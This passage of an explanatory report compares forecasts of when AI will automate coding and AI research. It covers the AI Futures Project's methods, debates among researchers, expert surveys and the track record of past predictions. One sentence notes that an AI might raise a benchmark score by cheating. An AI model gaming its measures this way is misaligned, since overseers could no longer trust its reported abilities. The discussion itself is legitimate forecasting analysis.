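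The forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its present slope. Going from one hour to two may be harder for an AI than going from one month to two, because a system that can plan and correct itself for a month has most of the skills that two months require. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 44 months in the example shrink to 27. Researchers disagree strongly about whether this happens. It is also unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group looked for other methods for these reasons, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

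The measurements are becoming less reliable too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the best model two and a half months earlier. But METR has few very long tasks, and the best models now complete most of its suite, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

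Time horizons also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. An Automated Coder has to do the ordinary work of a company, which includes many tasks that have no automatic check.

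### The uplift calculation

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. In the simple version of the method, this quantity grows exponentially. The time until the Automated Coder is then

d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1)),

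where d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, U is the uplift today and T is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 after five months, then 5, 9 and 17 at five-month intervals, and 20 about a month after that. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

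The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Target uplift | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.3 | 5 months | 20 | 30 | Early 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

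The choice of target has little effect on the date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value that the group's full model implies, delays the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is an advantage over the time-horizon method, since nobody knows the target precisely in either case. The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it.

Kokotajlo's doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. Some of the jump came from an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

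Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always reported three times the true gain, uplift minus 1 would still have grown twelvefold, and the doubling time would be right. Only the starting point would be too high, and correcting it would add 1.6 doublings, or eight months. The error is worse if staff exaggerate more over time because each new model excites them more than the last. The survey then shows a faster rise than the real one, and every later date in the calculation comes out too early.

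Other evidence points to a much lower present uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If 1.04 were right, the same calculation would give 2030.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two ways of asking AI company staff about their uplift from AI. In informal polls at Anthropic, where employees answered with emoji, reported uplift reached 12 in October 2026. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep its best AI. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff, and Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The second question is better because it makes people weigh AI against something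 they value. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing its best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so their total uplift must be higher than 1.3. Both companies also asked about research work in general, not just coding.

In the full model, which is more elaborate than the formula, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and AI that speeds up research also speeds up its own improvement. The result still looks roughly exponential far from the Automated Coder milestone.

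### Revenue, and the agreement between the methods

The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. If customers pay for what AI can do, revenue should rise with capability. Companies also publish or leak revenue figures more readily than measurements of their engineers. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth every year, but Lifland and colleagues expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold.

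They then guess how much the leading company will earn when it has just built an Automated Coder. As an invented example, suppose it earns $50 billion a year now and the guess is $1 trillion. It would reach $1 trillion in 16 months if its earnings grew tenfold a year, and in 22 months if they grew fivefold, so a large change in the growth rate moves the date by only half a year.

The weak point is the link between revenue and ability, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much of its computing power a company reserves for customers. The two trends evidently don't always move together. When Patel interviewed Christiano in November, he asked why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that progress had doubled.

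With Kokotajlo's estimates, the three methods gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose all the inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried to choose them before looking at the results. All three methods also extrapolate the same few years of rapid growth, so a general slowdown in AI progress would make them all wrong.

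Each member of the group also uses their own judgement to adjust the model's output. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. One of his reasons is that AI might become technically skilled faster than it becomes trustworthy, and a company can't lay off its engineers if it has to check everything the AI tells it.

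### How the group's dates have moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting *AI 2027* in 2024. It had moved later by the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast. In 2024, Kokotajlo reasoned that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly needed to train that one ability.

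At the end of 2025, the group released a new model and moved its dates later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, had been 2030. His new median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

In April 2026 they reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons, the quality of Opus 4.6 and the spread of coding agents. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, but Lifland and Kokotajlo remained about as far apart as before. They used the same model and discussed the same evidence, so the remaining disagreement came from how they judged inputs that nobody can yet measure well.

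*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January, but both dates are wrong. He had given up 2027 as his median before *AI 2027* appeared. His January median for top-expert-dominating AI must have been around the end of 2030. In August that median was less than two and a half years away, and revisions since January had moved it earlier by a little over a year and a half. The 2034 date seems to come from the group's forecast of superintelligence, a later milestone. The article was also out of date when it appeared, because the group had by then twice moved its forecasts earlier.

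The next change was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029. The update also puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

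Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

They responded with several quick extrapolations. One extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Another extrapolates the uplift that staff report and gives mid-2028. They also filtered the thousands of simulated futures from their existing model, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

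That last result deserves little weight. If the model gave the observed acceleration a very low probability, it is probably wrong somewhere, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors tried to find out why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations are safer, but most of them depend on data from one company. Comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario gives a separate check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's and later at 75%, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

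Tadepalli thinks the group moved too far. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that this extra computing power explained much of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution was smaller than 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, takes a position in between. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

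All of the group's dates since August are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none. Comparisons between older and newer medians are therefore a little uncertain. The November forecast is also a poor guide to what the authors want or even expect, since it is subject to this condition and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause.

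### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He discussed this with Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and they agreed that AI was advancing quickly. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

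Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI can greatly improve itself without much more hardware or new data from the world. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he thinks progress will probably accelerate a great deal once that happens. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will produce such a runaway improvement within three years. He considers it possible but poorly supported by the evidence so far.

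Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees more than 50%. Erdil's median is much later because, in the other 80% of cases, he expects progress to need more hardware and data, which take years to accumulate. His milestone, full automation, is also broader because it includes physical work, while top-expert-dominating AI needs only cognitive skill. A person could consistently expect top-expert-dominating AI in 2032 and full automation in 2040.

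Another doubt is that language models don't improve with experience as a new employee does. An employee learns a company's habits, remembers last month's mistakes and is far more useful after a year than after a week. Goertzel has the same complaint about the models. Patel had argued for a year and a half that this shortcoming limits how much work AI can take over, and he still thinks so. He considers it "totally wrong" to call GPT-6 ready to automate all white-collar work.

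He no longer thinks that this puts superintelligence far off, because AI research may not require the missing ability. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and measuring the result, and AI learns such checkable work well, as it has learned mathematics. Automated researchers could then find a method that lets AI learn from experience, and developers could apply it to every other job. Kokotajlo similarly expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear relatively quickly once research accelerates.

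This reply depends on a narrower AI being able to supply something essential that current AI lacks. It may not be able to if AI research itself requires learning on the job. Some parts of research can't be measured quickly, such as choosing a promising direction and noticing over several months that it is leading nowhere.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, raised a related difficulty, which is that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to choose one that reflects real ability and that the AI can't raise by cheating. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered with measures that don't depend on any particular design: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that improvements in learning tend to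 spread to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images.

These are good examples of general tests, but some address Wu's objection better than others. Predicting text is easy to measure, and language models are already trained to do it, yet models that excel at it still can't edit Patel's videos. Skill at unfamiliar games is closer to learning on the job, so a high score there would be more convincing evidence that the gap is closing. But that skill might not carry over to an office, where goals are vague and feedback arrives late.

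Another worry is that AI may improve mainly because people collect better data, in which case faster research into algorithms would not help much. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and the use of AI-generated text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expert knowledge of other fields. An automated researcher could presumably do them as well.

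The study covers only public data sets and pre-training. To teach a model to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract, developers may need records of people doing those things, and may have to wait while the AI tries them. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast later dates expect the delay here, between the superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts in every field. METR measured only progress within an AI company, so its report does not cover this step and gave anyone who doubted it in October no reason to change their mind in November.

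## What do surveys of experts say about the date and about the gap to superintelligence?

The forecasters discussed so far chose to publish their views, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to do that. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have published a forecast, and they produce dates much later than 2029. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100. Most researchers also doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly. The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

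### Polls from 1972 to 2013

Around 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom's summary of the early polls, 1% answered ten years, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% longer.

In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that founded AI research. The organisers asked the audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said never and 50 said more than fifty years. Only nine said it could happen within 25 years, by 2031, a range that includes the 2029 date Kurzweil had been predicting since 1999.

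People who worked on AGI expected it sooner, but not as soon as Ben Goertzel did. At the 2009 AGI conference, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel handed out a non-anonymous paper questionnaire. 21 attendees filled it in, and the response rate is unknown. They gave a 50% chance that AI could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. That same year, Ben Goertzel was speaking of seven years to a positive singularity. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled the Winter Intelligence Conference anonymously and received 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. The median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

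To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They used the weak definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
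| Two conferences on AGI in Oxford | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median for attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the answers. The other groups all gave dates close to 2050. People who go to AGI conferences mostly believe that AGI can be built, and they were more than six times as likely to reply as the Greek researchers. This makes 2050 a better summary than 2040 of the poll's results for AI researchers in general.

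### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its researchers write to every author they can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences or journals. In 2022 they used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. In October 2023 they used six venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

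The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents could claim a $50 reward. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, both measures were meant to reduce non-response bias, which arises when people with certain opinions are less likely to reply.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and 774 others about full automation of labour. These were the dates for a 50% chance.

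| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, since those from the four new venues held much the same views as those from the original two. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so the field as a whole did not rule out a date as early as Goertzel's.

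Respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and the 2023 survey, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. The expected date for HLMI moved much more. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a date 37 years away has more room to move than one ten years away. But it suggests that respondents based their HLMI forecasts more on a general impression of the field than on a calculation from what machines still have to learn.

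AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026.

### Why one survey gives several dates

The forecast date depends most on which milestone the survey asks about. The 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after HLMI, although the two should happen at almost the same time and both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

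Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

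The wording of the HLMI question itself also affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same belief, but the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had the same bias. One possible reason is that the list of 10, 20 and 40 years makes 10 years look early, so people give HLMI a low probability of existing by then.

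Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

| How the 2023 survey arrived at the date | Date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name the year for a given chance | 2040 |
| Human level in the respondent's own area, projected from past progress | 2042 |
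| HLMI, both kinds of answer combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents name the chance for a given year | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour, both kinds of answer combined | 2116 |

The result also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent supplies only three points, for example a 10% chance in 10 years, 20% in 20 years and 35% in 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to these points to estimate when that person would reach 50%. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

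The curve 1 − e^(−0.0108t), where t is years from now, comes within one percentage point of all three of this invented respondent's answers. It belongs to the gamma family and amounts to a constant chance of about 1% a year. A lognormal curve, which has a longer tail, fits the answers equally well. The constant-chance curve reaches 50% after 64 years and 90% after about 210, while the lognormal takes 72 years and about 500. The respondent gave no forecast beyond 40 years, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

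Late dates are the most sensitive to this. The 2116 date for full automation was 93 years away in 2023, but respondents who gave chances for fixed years usually considered no more than 50 years ahead, so any later date for them is an extrapolation.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by Tom Adamczewski, recommends replacing the single median year with two points. It pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations and concludes that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A newspaper could therefore cite AI Impacts to report either that AI researchers consider human-level AI as likely as not by 2047 or that they consider it unlikely by 2048. The two-point forecast better reflects the researchers' uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the full-automation answers, which are the most open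 to suspicion.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the most recent large survey, the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people with a tested record of accurate predictions on other subjects) and members of the public.

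The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the institute's definition, which covers only non-physical work. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

To get the overall chance for a given year, one multiplies by the 80%.

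| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this reading, the typical expert sees a one-in-five chance of AGI ten years after Goertzel's and Kurzweil's date.

Multiplying the medians gives only a rough guide because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose a panel has three members. One gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 60% chance by 2039. Another gives 80% and 10%, and the last gives 30% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2039 are 57%, 8% and 7.5%, with a median of 8%. The error mostly disappears if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which seems likely.

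The question's wording probably makes the panel's dates a little late. A panel member who expects AGI in 2035 might also expect colleagues to argue until 2038 about whether it has arrived, and the question is about the later date. A delay of some years is believable, given how little agreement followed the announcements that AGI had arrived in September 2026. But it could not explain most of the two decades between the panel's median and 2029.

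The same panel predicted time horizons, and its answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each would need about two and a half to three years. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

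Panel members probably answered the two questions separately, using their sense of the current pace for one and a general caution about the future for the other, though they may have had reasons to expect such an abrupt slowdown. If caution did shape their answer, it probably affects the AGI date too. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, while the public expected it in 2037.

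Experts have slowly raised their expectations of AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these respondents changed their answer by no more than one level. The average expert now gives an 11% chance to level 10, the level that would most clearly fit superintelligence.

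The experts also disagree strongly, which the median doesn't show. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The spring survey is already somewhat dated, because panel members answered it before OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem and six months before METR's report on Anthropic. That report persuaded the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts sharply earlier.

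### The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty. AI Impacts later asked nearly the same question, and in 2023 put it to 282 respondents.

Goertzel expects AI to be far above human level between one and a half and three years after reaching it, so the two-year answers come close to testing his forecast directly. To estimate the chance for the years in between, suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each year from the second to the thirtieth, if it has not arrived already. With a chance p after two years and q after thirty, the chance after t years is then

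1 − (1 − p) × ((1 − q) / (1 − p))^((t − 2) / 28).

The last two columns below come from this formula, not from the respondents.

| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Within 5 years, estimated | Even chance after, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 15% | 90% | 32% | 9 years |
| Philosophy and theory of AI, 2012 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 22 years |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 5% | 55% | 12% | 26 years |
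| Most-cited authors, 2013 | 5% | 50% | 11% | 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 15% | 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 22 years |

A curve that puts more of the probability in the early years would raise the five-year estimate for 2023 from 17% to about 22%, which would barely change the comparison. Goertzel's forecast of a few years is a minority view in every group, even among people who attend AGI conferences. The conference attendees do agree with him that superintelligence will very probably come within a generation of human-level AI. The most-cited authors gave even that no more than a 50% chance, so Müller and Bostrom's summary that "experts expect" superintelligence in less than thirty years does not describe their view.

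The two-year answer was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, perhaps because respondents have no detailed model of what happens after HLMI. Müller and Bostrom measured the two years from a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person. AI Impacts measured them from a machine that does every task better than human workers, including AI research, which should be much closer to superintelligence. Yet the chance given for a transition within two years hardly changed. Respondents seem to have judged whether two years sounds too short, without working out what such a machine could do in that time.

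AI Impacts also set a lower bar for superintelligence than its phrase "vastly better than humans at all professions" suggests. In the question, it explained that "vastly better" could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that worked only slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would count. The same respondents might have given less than 10% for an intellect far beyond the best humans.

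Another 298 respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. Their median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Both figures are higher than those for superintelligence. The two sets of estimates could be consistent, because millions of copies of a human-level researcher might speed up technology a great deal without any of them being superintelligent.

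The remaining 299 read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further improvements, and within five years this could make technological progress more than ten times faster. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
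|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median falls just inside the middle band, since 47% of respondents chose one of the two lower bands and 29% chose one of the two higher bands. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Respondents supported the argument somewhat more here than in the question about technological progress, where the formula above gives about 31% within five years. The word "could" may explain the difference, since a person can agree that a feedback loop could make progress ten times faster and still think it probably won't.

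### Who answers and who does not

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so the people who didn't respond could have held quite different views. Enthusiasts may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about AGI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys can overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety probably reply more often, but only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them expected HLMI early, they could not have changed the result much.

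Other evidence suggests that the surveyed population as a whole expects HLMI before 2047. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the mailing list, and they expect HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. Senior researchers also responded less often, with those who had more than 1,000 citations responding at 69% of the average rate. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes, but that result doesn't show whether seniority affects forecasts of the date.

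O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided they are. The first criticism is fair, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting dates. The second applies better to the headlines than to the survey, because AI Impacts collects three points from each person to measure uncertainty and publishes the spread.

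Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, is larger but reached a smaller share of its population. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. They asked about worries and benefits instead of dates.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't rule out an early date, because AGI could come from a different method. Goertzel agrees with the 76% but still expects AGI by about 2029 because he thinks another method will work.

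The AI Impacts survey's largest omission is probably the staff of AI companies. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, so it doesn't invite engineers who work on unreleased models and publish nothing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

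By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, though they say the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Because people chose whether to sign, the number doesn't measure what share of employees agree, and someone who gave rapid acceleration only a 10% chance could still sign.

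Company researchers see new models months before anyone else, and they see how much of their own work AI takes over. They also chose their employers, often because they already believed that AGI was near, and many would profit if it were. There are too few of them to change a median over thousands of authors by much. Whether their opinions deserve extra weight depends on how much of the relevant evidence is visible only inside the companies. They may know considerably more than a professor about how fast AI is improving AI research, but they have little advantage in predicting the distant future of surgery or truck driving.

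## How accurate have earlier AI forecasts been?

Most surveyed experts expect human-level AI long after 2029. One way to judge between them and people who predict earlier dates is to check whose past forecasts were right. For decades, the dates people predicted for human-level AI passed without it. In 2025 and 2026, most of the forecasts that proved wrong were too late, and AI passed several milestones years before experts had expected.

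### The founders' predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool a human judge 30% of the time in a short conversation. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, almost four times as long. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

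The AI founders' headline predictions are not a fair sample of what researchers thought, because people repeat them for how badly they failed. In Donald Michie's poll of about 1972, only 18% of computer scientists expected human-level AI within twenty years, so these founders were more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% date if the forecaster gave one. If the only date was for AI slightly above or below human level, he used it without correction.

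The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as in 34% of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 39% of the other 33. An even spread over the following fifty years would have put 20% of the predictions in any ten-year range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

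By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and these followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The evidence is weak, partly because 15 is a small number and partly because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. Someone who said in 1990 that AI was fifty years away could not be among the failures.

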